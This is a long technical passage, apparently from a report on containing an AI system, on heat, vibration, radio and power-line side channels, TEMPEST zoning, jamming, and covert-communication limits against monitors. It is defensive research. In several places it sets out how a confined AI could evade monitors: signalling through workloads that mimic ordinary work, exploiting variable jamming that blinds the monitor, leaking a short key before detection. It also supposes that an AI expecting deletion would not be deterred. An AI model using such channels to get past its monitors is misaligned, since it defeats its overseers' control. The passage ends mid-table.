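Here r is the vibration's frequency divided by the natural frequency, which is the frequency at which the rack would bounce on its springs if someone pushed it. The damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly the bouncing dies away. Whatever the damping, T equals 1 when r is √2, about 1.4, so an isolator reduces only vibrations above about 1.4 times its natural frequency. The table shows the results for a natural frequency of 5 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.05.

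| Vibration frequency | Force reaching the floor | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 101% | +0.1 dB |
| 5 Hz | 1,005% | +20 dB |
| 7.1 Hz | 100% | 0 dB |
| 50 Hz | 1.4% | −37 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.05% | −66 dB |

More damping would lower the peak at 5 Hz but let more vibration through at high frequencies. Softer springs lower the natural frequency, but they soon become impractical. The rack's weight compresses a 5 Hz spring by one centimetre, and a 1 Hz spring by 25 centimetres.

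Slow movements therefore reach the floor at full strength, but frequencies below 7 Hz can't carry much data. If the signal were as strong as the noise, the capacity would be about 7 bits per second, and if it were 100 times stronger, about 47. Few parts of a computer can push hard on a floor at such low frequencies, so the real figure is probably far lower. A defender who wants a guarantee has to measure that force, since the isolators don't limit it.

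Any rigid connection between the rack and the building lets vibration bypass the isolators. Ear to the Ground recommends flexible connections for mechanical equipment and an inner shell decoupled from the main building for rooms that need the most isolation. The earth connection can be a flexible metal braid.

Cooling pipes are harder to isolate because the water inside them carries sound too. A flexible hose interrupts vibration in the pipe wall, but sound can still travel through the water. The heat exchanger that helps to block electric current lets almost all sound through. The earlier formula, with the impedance of water instead of air, gives a loss of about 2 dB at 100 kHz for a steel plate half a millimetre thick, and almost none at 10 kHz.

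MIRI's waterfall works much better. Sound loses about 30 dB passing from water into air and another 30 dB re-entering water, so a complete break in the stream reduces sound by roughly 60 dB. But the splash also makes noise, and its loudness depends on the flow, so the pump should run at a fixed speed that the confined system can't change.

### Heat

Sound and vibration contain only a tiny part of the energy that a computer uses, so a barrier can keep them inside without harm, but heat has to get out. A 100-kilowatt rack would warm ten cubic metres of water by 8.6 degrees Celsius every hour, so water that started at 20 degrees would boil in a little over nine hours. Insulating the walls only sends more of the heat out through the cooling pipes.

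A battery doesn't hide the rack's heat output, because the rack releases heat as soon as it uses the energy. Anyone who can measure the temperature of the outgoing cooling water can follow the rack's workload, unless something smooths out the temperature changes.

A large tank of water can do some of this smoothing because it warms and cools slowly. Its time constant, τ, is roughly how long it takes to respond to a change in load:

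τ = M c / K

M is the mass of the water, and c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, about 4,186 joules. K is the rate at which the cooling system removes heat for each degree that the tank is warmer than the water on the building's side. Ten cubic metres of water weigh 10,000 kilograms, so if the cooling system removes 10 kilowatts per degree, τ is 4,186 seconds, or about 70 minutes.

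Suppose the rack's load rises and falls smoothly by 40 kilowatts either side of an average of 60. The tank divides the size of that swing by √[1 + (2πτ/t)²], where t is the duration of one cycle. The table applies to a well-mixed tank and a constant water temperature on the building's side.

| Time for one cycle | Swing in heat leaving | Swing in tank temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 watts | 0.00015 °C |
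| 1 minute | 91 watts | 0.009 °C |
| 1 hour | 5.4 kilowatts | 0.5 °C |
| 1 day | 38 kilowatts | 3.8 °C |

The tank removes nearly all of the fast changes but almost none of the daily ones, and what remains can still carry data. Running for one minute at 100 kilowatts rather than 20 makes the tank 0.115 degrees warmer. An outsider who could read the temperature once a minute, to a thousandth of a degree, would see one of at most 117 values each time. That is at most 6.9 bits per reading, or 0.11 bits per second, just above the rate at which the Orange Book recommends that administrators be able to audit a channel. At that rate, about 12 pages of text could leak over a 30-day experiment. Faster or more precise readings would raise the limit.

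A tank with ten times as much water reduces the leak only by about half, because there are still up to 13 possible readings, which can carry 3.7 bits.

The defender can do better by removing heat at a fixed rate, whatever the tank's temperature. Like the battery, the tank then hides every change in load until it gets too hot or too cold. A surplus of 40 kilowatts warms the tank's ten cubic metres by 3.4 degrees in an hour, so during a long run of heavy work the defender would eventually have to change the cooling rate or slow the rack down.

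To prevent this, the total heat has to stay constant over time. The defender can keep it constant with fixed-load execution in the processors, or by putting the resistor that burns off unused electricity in the tank. The heat produced each day then matches the fixed cooling rate, and the tank only has to absorb differences within the day.

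## Removing emitters and keeping receivers at a distance

Shields, filters and water tanks weaken a signal that the computer has already produced. A defender can also remove the parts that signal best and keep possible receivers too far away to pick up a usable signal.

### Radios, loudspeakers and lights

Many computers contain parts designed to emit signals, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, loudspeakers, screens and indicator lights. A server doing AI work needs hardly any of them. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* tells designers to hardwire all equipment in a protected room and permits no wireless devices. The defender should physically remove unneeded emitters, or at least cut their power, because software can switch a disabled radio back on.

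Removing emitters weakens the strongest signal the system can send. A Wi-Fi radio transmits roughly 100 milliwatts. If the strongest stray emission from the rest of the computer is a microwatt, removing the radio lowers the maximum signal by 50 dB and costs almost nothing. In the earlier example of a 100 dB enclosure, a microwatt of stray power could carry at most 36,000 bits per second, compared with 3.6 billion if the Wi-Fi radio were still inside.

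The defender can't remove the last microwatt in the same way, because it comes from changing currents in the processors, memory and power converters that the computer needs. According to *Compromised emissions*, a guide from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), physical law makes such emissions unavoidable. The transmission through 15 centimetres of concrete used only parts that every computer needs, so removing the radios and loudspeakers would not have prevented it.

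Removal is the clearest example of an ignorance-based safeguard. The system gains nothing from knowing that the radio is gone, but a defender who relies on removal alone assumes that no remaining part can transmit in its place. The protection ends when the system finds one that can.

To rule that out, the defender would need a complete list of what every part can emit, alone and in combination with the others. German rules take combinations into account. Under BSI's *Glossary*, testers approve a computer, monitor, keyboard and mouse as a single set, and swapping or adding one component creates a new, unapproved set. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Instruction interministérielle n° 300 relative à la protection contre les signaux compromettants* (2014) puts a commercial machine in the category that offers the least protection if its hardware has been modified or it runs with its case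 open. A server would therefore drop into that category if someone removed its radio. This makes some sense because a missing card can leave a hole in a metal case, and the defender should measure the machine again after the removal.

### The evolved radio

An automated search that accidentally produced a radio receiver is the best-known case of hardware acquiring a function nobody planned. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the search, which was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, using ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer used programmable switches to try wiring patterns on a real circuit board, scored each one, and combined and altered the best to make the next generation. Because transistors almost never start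 to oscillate by chance, the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals happened to stay stable for the two milliseconds that each test lasted. The printed metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial.

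Other circuits in the same line of research also depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering, some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains.

These results are a strong reason not to trust a parts list. The board had no radio and no component sold as an aerial, and the search contained no information about either. Modelling would not have given much warning either. When the researchers simulated one of the oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuit didn't oscillate.

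The experiment is much weaker evidence about how much a confined AI could send. The circuits received radio signals but did not transmit a message. The search could also rewire its own hardware, which software on an ordinary processor can't do. Digital chips push their transistors fully on or fully off, so that small outside influences make no difference. Bird and three co-authors later wrote that the circuits' behaviour was possible only because the experiment had relaxed many conventional engineering constraints.

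The search also received a score after every attempt. A confined system that couldn't measure its own emissions would be unable to tell whether an attempt had worked, which is a good reason to remove microphones and unneeded radio receivers along with the emitters. But an advanced AI wouldn't have to search blindly, since it could reason from physics and what it knows about the hardware.

### Inspections and random samples

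Someone has to check that the radios are gone and that no supplier or employee has added another. MIRI describes several levels of inspection, from looking over the equipment, to opening servers, X-raying components and comparing them with a known good example, to taking hardware apart in ways that destroy it. Inspectors could look over most of a data centre, but destructive inspection is practical only for a sample.

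If a fraction p of the racks contains a hidden transmitter, and inspectors pick n racks at random and never overlook one, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the racks contain a transmitter, sampling ten racks gives a 65 per cent chance of finding one, and sampling 29 gives a 95 per cent chance. If only 1 per cent contain a transmitter, a 95 per cent chance requires sampling 299. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million a rack, destroying ten costs $40 million and destroying 299 costs about $1.2 billion.

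The formula overestimates the chance of success because it assumes that inspectors recognise every hidden transmitter. If they recognise only half, p is effectively halved, and the chance of success with ten racks falls from 65 to 40 per cent. MIRI is not sure whether destructive inspection favours the defender or the attacker, and relies partly on the threat of such inspection to deter a state.

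Inspecting a sample of racks works better for MIRI's problem, which is detecting a state's hidden workload, than for confining an AI. A state that wants to run a large hidden workload probably has to tamper with many racks, but a confined AI needs only one transmitter to send a short message. If the transmitter is in one of 100 racks, inspecting ten at random will miss it 90% of the time. A confined system may occupy only a few racks, though, in which case inspectors can open them all.

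Inspectors looking for forbidden parts will also miss a transmitter if the signal comes from an approved part. A power converter that emits too much may be in every rack, so p is 1, but inspectors who consider it legitimate will pass it every time. An emission test avoids this problem because it measures what the device emits, whichever part is responsible. Germany requires this test for each individual device before it handles classified information, according to BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*. But a test covers only what the device was doing at the time.

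### How signals weaken with distance

Emissions from the remaining parts weaken as they spread. Far from its source, a radio wave spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB, and a tenfold increase in distance causes a loss of 20 dB.

Within about a sixth of a wavelength of a small magnetic source, the field's strength falls with the cube of the distance, so its power falls with the sixth power of the distance. Doubling the distance reduces the power by 18 dB, and increasing it tenfold reduces the power by 60 dB. The table shows the loss compared with a receiver one metre away.

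| Distance | Radio waves | Slow magnetic fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 dB | 18 dB |
| 10 m | 20 dB | 60 dB |
| 20 m | 26 dB | 78 dB |
| 100 m | 40 dB | 120 dB |
| 1,000 m | 60 dB | 180 dB |

The last magnetic figure holds only below about 48 kHz, because at higher frequencies 1,000 metres no longer counts as close.

100 metres of empty ground weakens radio waves much less than a good shield does. It provides 40 dB of attenuation, so a million times as much power gets through as with 100 dB of shielding. To get 100 dB from distance alone, a defender would have to keep everyone 100 kilometres away.

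Distance works better against low-frequency magnetic fields. The modular shielded room in the earlier comparison provides only 20 dB of reduction at 1 kHz, and moving the receiver from 1 metre to 2.2 metres achieves the same. Shielding and distance therefore complement each other, because distance is most effective at the low frequencies where metal is weakest.

The 18 dB rule applies only to a source that is small compared with its distance from the receiver, which a long power cable is not. The magnetic field of a single long wire falls by only 6 dB each time the distance doubles, and that of two parallel wires carrying current out and back falls by 12 dB. A supply cable that runs along the edge of the site can undo much of the benefit of putting the computer in the middle.

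Distance can make a large difference when a computer is already shielded. The limit of 36,000 bits per second for the 100 dB enclosure assumed a receiver that caught all the escaping power. If nobody can get within 100 metres and that power spreads evenly in all directions, a one-square-metre antenna catches at most about one part in 126,000 of it. The limit then falls to about 0.3 bits per second, below the one bit per second that the Orange Book found acceptable. Without the enclosure, the limit for the same antenna and distance would be about 2.8 billion bits per second.

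However, these limits depend on the listener's equipment. An antenna of 100 square metres would raise the first limit to about 28 bits per second. A gap in the shield may also leak power mostly in one direction, and a listener in that direction would receive more.

### TEMPEST zones

Governments turn these distances into rules by dividing buildings into zones. *Kansallinen TEMPEST-ohje* (2022), a guide from the Finnish communications agency Traficom, follows NATO and EU principles and assigns zones by the distance from the computer to the edge of the area that the organisation controls. A room too close to that edge can still qualify for a better zone if a measurement shows that the building weakens the signal enough.

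| Zone | Distance to the edge | Measured attenuation instead | Equipment for secret information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 20 m | Below 0 dB | Class A |
| 1 | 20 to 100 m | 0 to 14 dB | Class B |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 m | 14 to 34 dB | Class C |
| 3 | 1,000 m or more | 34 dB or more | Ordinary commercial equipment |

The 14 and 34 dB thresholds match the 6 dB rule, under which a radio wave would lose 14 dB between 20 and 100 metres from its source and 34 dB between 20 and 1,000 metres.

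Agencies differ slightly on how well ordinary walls block emissions. BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* says that only metal shields efficiently and that masonry, glass, concrete and wood are no significant obstacle. Traficom advises putting the equipment in a windowless room behind several walls, since brick weakens a signal more than glass does. Following this advice takes little effort, but a defender should rely only on signal reduction that measurements confirm.

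Classes A to C correspond to levels in SDIP-27, the NATO standard for testing equipment. Its emission limits are classified, but the assumed distances are public. According to Test & Measurement Tips, Level A assumes that a listener is one metre away or in the next room, Level B assumes 20 metres and Level C assumes 100 metres, or an equivalent loss through walls. Equipment must emit less if the listener is assumed to be closer. Germany decides case by case on sites where a listener could get within 8 metres, according to BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones*.

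At the other extreme, BSI notes that many unmodified commercial devices already meet its requirements for zone 3. That is reasonable for a trusted computer that leaks by accident, but the zone distances assume ordinary emissions. If a program could make the computer emit 20 dB more than it did in the test, a listener at 100 metres would receive as much power as the rules expected at 10 metres. Before relying on a zone, the defender needs an upper limit on what the hardware can emit, whatever software it runs.

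The zones also rest on an assumption about how strong a signal the receiver needs. BSI describes the goal as keeping the signal at the perimeter below a maximum level, which makes sense if a listener needs at least that much to reconstruct a secret. A program that signals deliberately can send more slowly and repeat itself, so a listener could recover a short message from a weaker signal. Outsiders can't calculate how much margin the NATO limits leave, because the limits are classified.

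ANSSI puts the range of accidental radiated signals at up to a few tens of metres, and of signals on wires at up to several hundred metres. The range can be very long if the emissions couple with a radio transmitter, so a protected zone has to exclude transmitters as well as receivers.

### Keeping receivers out

Every channel needs an outside receiver. Denying the system a receiver works even against emissions that nobody has thought of, whereas removing emitters requires a list of what the computer can emit. But to keep receivers out, the defender has to know who and what is inside the perimeter at all times.

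Traficom defines the controlled area as one where nobody can set up listening equipment, or where the organisation can detect such equipment and has the right to remove it. The legal right matters because a company may be able to see a van parked across the street but have no power to move it. The area also extends upwards and downwards, and Traficom warns that modern technology may allow someone to get equipment onto the roof.

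*Phenomenology TEMPEST* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024), a piece of French engineering guidance, similarly assumes that the security zone keeps out every hostile person, so the worst case is a listener at its boundary. This isn't quite enough for a confined AI, because the person carrying the receiver needn't be hostile. A visitor's phone contains a microphone, a camera, a magnetic sensor and several radios. If someone has compromised the phone, it could record inside the room and pass on the recording later.

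A phone one metre from the computer receives a radio signal 40 dB stronger than it would at 100 metres, and a slow magnetic signal up to 120 dB stronger. Even at 10 bits per second, the phone could collect a page and a half of text during an hour's visit.

Staff and visitors have to leave phones, smartwatches, fitness trackers and wireless earphones outside. Hearing aids and pacemakers are harder to exclude, since many have radios and their owners can't leave them in a locker. The simplest answer may be to give those people work outside the innermost room. Guards' two-way radios are also a problem. So are cameras, smoke detectors and other sensors on the building's own network, which can act as receivers and which checks at the door won't catch because the defender installed them.

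The SL5 facility requirements allow guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is accessible in the room, and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. In five minutes, an intruder with a receiver could collect about 375 characters at 10 bits per second. The intruder could also leave a small device behind, so the guards have to search the room before the system runs again.

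A listener outside the perimeter is harder to catch. Traficom describes this kind of spying as a long operation that typically leaves no trace and is run from the same building, a neighbouring one or a parked vehicle. It therefore allows organisations to accept the use of unprotected equipment as a general residual risk if they move the equipment at least a kilometre at least every 60 days, so that a spy has to start again. It doesn't allow this for secret EU or NATO information. This method would work poorly for an AI system, because racks are hard to move and a deliberate signal could help an accomplice find the new location.

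A power cable, air duct or metal pipe can carry emissions across even a well-guarded perimeter. The signal on a conductor doesn't spread out in all directions, so the 6 dB rule doesn't apply, and the useful distance ends at the first place where a stranger could tap the conductor. BSI therefore requires the organisation to have sole control over all such infrastructure within the zone. An organisation that shares a building usually can't meet this requirement, and has to use Level A equipment or a shielded enclosure with filters on every outgoing line.

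France treats conductors separately, because its zoning of rooms covers only radiated signals. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, calls for a smaller protected space around each machine, free of any equipment or conductor that doesn't need to be there. This includes disused wiring, such as an old telephone line that a previous tenant left in the wall. The line still conducts, and the defender may not know where it ends.

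## Added noise and emission monitoring

An overlooked telephone line or a visitor's phone can bring an outside receiver much closer to the computer than the perimeter is meant to allow. A defender can prepare for this by adding noise that drowns out the computer's emissions and installing sensors that raise an alarm if the computer starts to signal.

### How much noise it takes

Channel capacity depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so ten times as much noise has the same effect as 10 dB of extra shielding. MIRI combines the two in one formula:

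C ≤ B log₂(1 + aP / J)

P is the power of the strongest signal the computer can send undetected, a is the fraction of that power that gets through the barrier, and J is the power of the added noise at the receiver.

Adding noise never reduces the capacity to zero, because a receiver can average the noise out. If the sender repeats a signal a million times and the receiver adds up the results, the signal grows a millionfold but the noise only a thousandfold, because its random ups and downs partly cancel. A signal that began with a millionth of the noise's power is then as strong as the noise. But averaging takes time. In a band 10,000 hertz wide, a signal that weak can carry at most one bit every 69 seconds, and doubling the noise doubles that time.

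The amount of noise needed depends on where the noise source is placed. Suppose again that a computer in a 100 dB enclosure emits a microwatt of stray radio power, somewhere in a band ten gigahertz wide. Thermal noise alone limits the leak to about 36,000 bits per second. A 14-watt noise source beside the computer would reduce this to about 1,000, which is low enough for MIRI's purposes. Reducing it to one bit per second would take 14 kilowatts, because the enclosure weakens the noise as much as the signal.

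If the noise source is outside the enclosure, the wall weakens only the signal. About 1.4 microwatts of noise is then enough to limit the leak to one bit per second. The defender could put the source between two enclosures, so that the outer one keeps the noise in. MIRI's design instead puts the source inside a single enclosure and aims it at the racks, because the design must also stop neighbouring racks from signalling to each other.

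The law also restricts radio noise. In the United States, private companies may not operate radio jammers, even on their own premises, with very few exceptions. MIRI suggests that enclosing the jammer may help, but doesn't settle whether that would make it legal. A room with 60 dB of shielding would let out only 14 microwatts from a 14-watt noise source, which is unlikely to disturb anyone. The defender should still ask the regulator first, because the ban applies whether or not the jammer causes harm.

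### Noise the system can't predict or avoid

These figures hold only if neither the system nor the receiver can predict the noise, because anyone who knows the noise in advance can subtract it. A noise generator usually starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. Like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, the seed has to stay secret from the system and from anyone outside.

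In an arms control agreement, the two sides also have to trust each other's random numbers. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use coin-flip protocols in their data centre gateway, where both sides contribute to each number so that neither can choose it.

The noise source also has to be outside the system's control. Software that generates noise on the same processors is a poor choice, because the system might change it or switch it off. A separate device should have its own power supply, so that changes in the rack's load can't affect the noise.

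Noise has to be strong in every band the hardware can use. If the 14-watt source in the example missed a gap one megahertz wide, only thermal noise would mask a signal in that gap. The limit would go back up from 1,000 bits per second to about 35,600, even though the source would still cover 99.99 per cent of the band.

Finally, the noise has to be present wherever a receiver might be. Someone with a directional antenna can partly separate a signal from noise that comes from another direction, and a receiver held against a leaking seam may pick up a lot of signal and little noise. Spreading several noise sources around the computer would make the signal harder to isolate. Between two enclosures, the defender can also use a thousand times more noise power than the calculation requires, which is still only 1.4 milliwatts.

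### Why Gaussian noise works best

Some kinds of noise hide a signal better than others of the same power. If the noise only jumps between +10 and −10 volts, a receiver can usually tell which value it took and subtract it. Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, is the hardest to remove this way.

Information theorists prove this by treating the problem as a game. The sender chooses a type of signal and the defender chooses a type of noise, each with a limit on average power, and the score is the amount of information that gets through. At the solution, the signal and the noise are both Gaussian, and neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. *Entropy Inequalities and Gaussian Comparisons* (2022) extends this result to a sender who learns something about the noise and adapts to it, which matters for a confined system that might sense the jammer through its own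 hardware.

The defender doesn't need to know what the system is sending, either. *On Optimal Jamming Over an Additive Noise Channel* (2013) describes a related game, scored on the receiver's accuracy, in which the jammer can observe the sender's message. If the message and the channel's own noise are both Gaussian, the jammer does best to ignore the message and produce independent Gaussian noise. In other versions of the game, the best noise isn't always Gaussian.

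### Jamming a timing channel

Delay serves the same purpose as noise against messages hidden in the timing of a data link's packets. *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels* (Giles and Hajek, 2002) analyses a game between a sender who chooses when packets leave and a jammer who delays them. It considers jammers with a limit on the longest delay, the average delay or the number of packets they can store.

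For jammers with a limit on the longest delay, they found a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone. They also found that a jammer does well if it collects packets and releases them in batches at regular intervals. This erases the packets' original timing within each interval, whereas a receiver can average out random delays, even though those seem closer to noise.

The number of packets in each batch can still carry information. If a link releases up to ten packets every second, there are 11 possible batch sizes, which can carry at most 3.5 bits per second. The defender can remove this leak by adding dummy packets until every batch has ten. With batching and padding, packets wait up to a second and the link always carries its maximum traffic. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway also re-times packets to remove timing channels, but it has to keep delays short for paying customers.

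### False alarms and misses

Added noise limits what a receiver can learn from a signal even if nobody notices it, while monitoring helps only if the signal is detected. Because its readings are noisy, a monitor can miss a signal from the computer or raise a false alarm when there is none. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

A simple monitor measures the average power in a band and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Noise makes this average fluctuate, but it fluctuates less when the monitor takes more readings. With a million readings, the typical fluctuation (one standard deviation) is 0.14 per cent of the noise power. A signal with 1 per cent of the noise's power would raise the average by seven times that much, so the monitor would almost certainly detect it.

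The threshold has to be high, because a monitor makes many decisions. If it made one every second and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. With a threshold of five standard deviations, a false alarm would occur about once every 40 days.

### The square-root law

To avoid detection, a sender has to keep its signal within the normal fluctuations of the monitor's readings, which limits how much it can send. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) that such a sender can deliver only on the order of √n bits in n uses of a channel with Gaussian noise. If it tries to send more, then as n grows, either the monitor almost certainly detects it or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. A simple power monitor is enough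 to enforce this limit.

Fluctuations in average power over n uses shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the hidden signal's power has to shrink at least as fast. The number of bits per use is roughly proportional to that power, so the total number of bits over n uses grows roughly in proportion to √n at most.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) derived the exact multiplier in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*. Suppose the sender accepts only a small risk of detection, so that the monitor's chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 90 per cent. (The total would be 100 per cent if the monitor learned nothing from its readings.) If the monitor and the outside receiver face equal noise, the sender can deliver about 0.2√n bits in n uses of the channel. The table shows the result for a channel 10,000 hertz wide, which has 20,000 uses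 a second.

| Time | Most the sender can deliver | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 bits | 29 bits per second |
| 1 hour | 1,730 bits | 0.48 bits per second |
| 1 day | 8,480 bits | 0.1 bits per second |
| 30 days | 46,500 bits | 0.02 bits per second |

The total for 30 days is about two pages of text. Giving the monitor a better signal-to-noise ratio than the receiver would reduce that total, and this is easy to arrange because the monitor can sit inside the enclosure. If the monitor's ratio is 60 dB better, the total falls by a factor of a million, to about a twentieth of a bit.

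### What the law assumes

The sender and receiver normally need to share a secret in advance so that the monitor can't recognise the signal. A confined system may never have had a chance to arrange one. But the upper limit holds however long the secret is, so the defender doesn't have to assume they have none.

The shared secret matters more when the monitor can also interfere with the signal. In *Covert Communication over Adversarially Jammed Channels*, Zhang, Bakshi and Jaggi (2018) studied a monitor that listens to a channel carrying ones and zeros and flips some of them on their way to the receiver. Without a shared secret, any message is either detectable or unreliable, but a very short secret is enough to avoid this. They show that fewer than 200 bits would be enough for a day's use of the channel in the table. Because this defence fails if an accomplice knows 200 bits, it is an ignorance-based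 safeguard, though it may still be worth having.

The law also assumes that the monitor knows when to listen. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a sender who secretly picks one of T possible times to transmit can deliver on the order of √(n log T) bits, at least until that number approaches n. The gain is modest because the logarithm grows slowly.

Timing channels are a more serious exception. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that a sender who shares a long enough secret with the receiver can hide information in the timing of a queue at a steady rate, so the total grows in proportion to time instead of its square root. Sending data in regular batches is therefore a better defence for data links than a monitor that looks for suspicious timing.

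### How careless jamming can help the sender

For a defender who adds noise, the most important assumption is that the strength of the noise is known. If it is known only to within 1 per cent, the monitor can't distinguish a signal that adds less than 1 per cent to the total power from ordinary noise, however many readings it takes. In the 10,000-hertz channel, such a signal could carry up to 144 bits per second indefinitely. Over 30 days, that is about 370 million bits instead of 46,500.

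*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) explains that a monitor unsure of the noise level can often measure it during quiet periods. But the paper proves that this doesn't work if a jammer keeps changing its power at random, because the monitor can't use the level in one period to predict the level in the next. The sender can then transmit at constant power and stay hidden, even from the best possible monitor.

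Their jammer was meant to help the sender, but they point out that a monitor's own jammer could have the same effect. The jammer doesn't have to vary its power if the path between it and the monitor keeps changing, as it might when people and equipment move around a room. The noise would reduce what the receiver could decode, but it would also hide the signal from the monitor.

Adding a noise source to limit capacity may therefore make the monitoring worse. The source's power should be steady, the monitor should have a record of it, and nothing should move between the two during an experiment. Sobers and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to use known noise that the monitor can subtract.

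### Listening through the noise

MIRI's design pairs each jammer with a sensor. The defender controls both, so the sensor can detect the computer's emissions much better than an outside receiver can. MIRI describes two methods based on a military practice called "look-through".

In the first method, the jammer pauses briefly while the sensor checks for transmissions. If the pauses are random and short enough, a sender can't stop in time. A radio wave travels three metres in only ten nanoseconds, so the electronics have to be very fast. Sound takes about nine milliseconds, which makes the method much easier for acoustic signals.

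An outside receiver can also pick up signals better when the jammer pauses. If the jammer in the earlier example paused for a thousandth of the time, up to 36 bits per second could leak through the 100 dB enclosure during those pauses. MIRI can tolerate that rate, but it would exceed the limit for a noise source meant to keep the leak to one bit per second.

In the second method, the jammer transmits continuously. The sensor receives a copy of the noise, or the seed that generated it, and subtracts the noise from the signal it picks up. MIRI cites *Known-Interference Cancellation in Cooperative Jamming* (Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment with three off-the-shelf radios about half a metre apart in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes. One radio transmitted noise, and a program at the receiver continually estimated how the noise had changed on the way, including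 the effect of small differences between the two radios' clocks. The program removed 39 dB of noise. Distortion and random noise in the jammer's own output prevented it from removing more.

Modelling the distortion helps considerably. In *High-Power Cooperative Jamming with Nonlinear Known-Interference Cancellation* (Pärlin, Turunen and colleagues, 2024), a program that modelled it removed 56 to 65 dB of the jamming in laboratory tests over cables, depending on how hard the amplifier was driven. Some noise remained because the radios' clocks jitter too fast for the program to track. MIRI's sensors could probably do at least as well, since a jammer and sensor in one device can share a clock.

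A strong signal from the computer interferes with the subtraction. Pärlin, Byman and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Feedback-Aided Known-Interference Cancellation*, found that when the signal was about 50 dB above the background, the noise left after subtraction was at least 20 dB above the background. This remaining noise is a problem for a soldier trying to decode the signal, but much less so for a monitor that only has to notice it, because a signal that strong is easy to detect.

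Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the monitor subtracts every signal it knows about. They find that the square-root law still holds, with a limit that depends on the noise left after subtraction. If all the jamming reaches the receiver and the monitor removes 39 dB of it, the 30-day total in the table falls from 46,500 bits to about 6. Removing 65 dB would cut it to about 0.015 bits. If the monitor removed none, the jamming would make no difference to the total, because it would hide the signal from the monitor as well as from the receiver.

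These totals are probably optimistic. Ahmadi and colleagues require the remaining noise to be Gaussian and of known strength, and they exclude lasting uncertainty about its level. The noise left in Pärlin's experiments came from distortion and clock jitter, which may be neither Gaussian nor steady.

### Signals that look like ordinary work

All these results come from comparing a signalling computer with a silent one, but a working computer always produces emissions. Its emissions and power draw change with each task, and a confined AI system may have a lot of influence over which tasks it does and when.

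*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves that, for channels with a fixed set of inputs, the square-root law applies if no mixture of the other inputs can imitate the output of the "off" state. If a system can signal through a sequence of tasks that looks like a normal day's work, the monitor has nothing unusual to detect, and the total amount leaked can grow in proportion to time.

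Monitoring works best where the computer should emit nothing. MIRI notes that an AI server has no legitimate need for ultrasonic transmitters, so a strong ultrasonic tone in the room would be good evidence of tampering. Monitoring works worst on the power cable, where large changes are normal.

MIRI expects a jammer and sensor to cut a power cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. Limiting it to 30 bits per second in a 10,000-hertz passband takes noise with about 480 times the signal's power, or 22 times its current. If a program can vary the rack's draw by one kilowatt, the noise would have to vary it by about 22 kilowatts, which is impractical. MIRI's figure therefore depends on the sensor forcing the sender to use a much fainter signal. The sensor can do this to a hidden transmitter at an unusual frequency, but not to a program whose kilowatt changes look like ordinary work. Stored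 energy is a better defence against those changes, and fixed-load execution would give the monitor a constant baseline to compare them with.

### Would getting caught deter an AI system?

MIRI relies on monitoring mainly as a deterrent, because the adversary it considers is a state, which loses if inspectors catch it once. The defence succeeds if the state expects to lose far more from getting caught than it expects to gain from cheating. The state also has to cheat for a long time to gain anything. Leaking a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits per second, for example, would take three and a half years. If a monitor had only a 1 per cent chance of detecting the leak each day, the state's chance of finishing undetected would be about one in 380,000.

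An AI system might need to leak only one short message. At the same rate, a 64-bit key would take about a hundredth of a second to send, so the same monitor would probably miss it. Random checks of records have the same weakness as inspections of a sample of racks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one in a thousand. If only one record in a million is false, the chance is about 0.3 per cent.

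The penalty may also mean less to an AI system. A state that breaks an agreement can face sanctions or retaliation. A system that expects its developers to delete or retrain it anyway may have so little to lose that even a high chance of getting caught wouldn't deter it. A system that expects people to keep using it if it behaves well has more to lose. Nobody yet knows how to tell which kind of system they have, so it would be unwise to base a containment limit on deterrence.

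Detection is useful even if it doesn't deter the system. If an alarm comes too late to stop a message, researchers can still learn from it that the system tried to send one, which may be the most important result of the experiment.

### Shutting down on an alarm

A monitor that cuts the power automatically can do more than deter, but it has to act before a useful message gets out. The table shows how much could leak through the 10,000-hertz channel before the monitor acts. The alarm threshold is five standard deviations, and each time listed gives the monitor about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the signal.

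| Signal power compared with noise at the monitor | Time to detect | Leak if monitor and receiver hear equally well | Leak if the monitor removes 39 dB of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.5 seconds | 670 bits | 0.09 bits |
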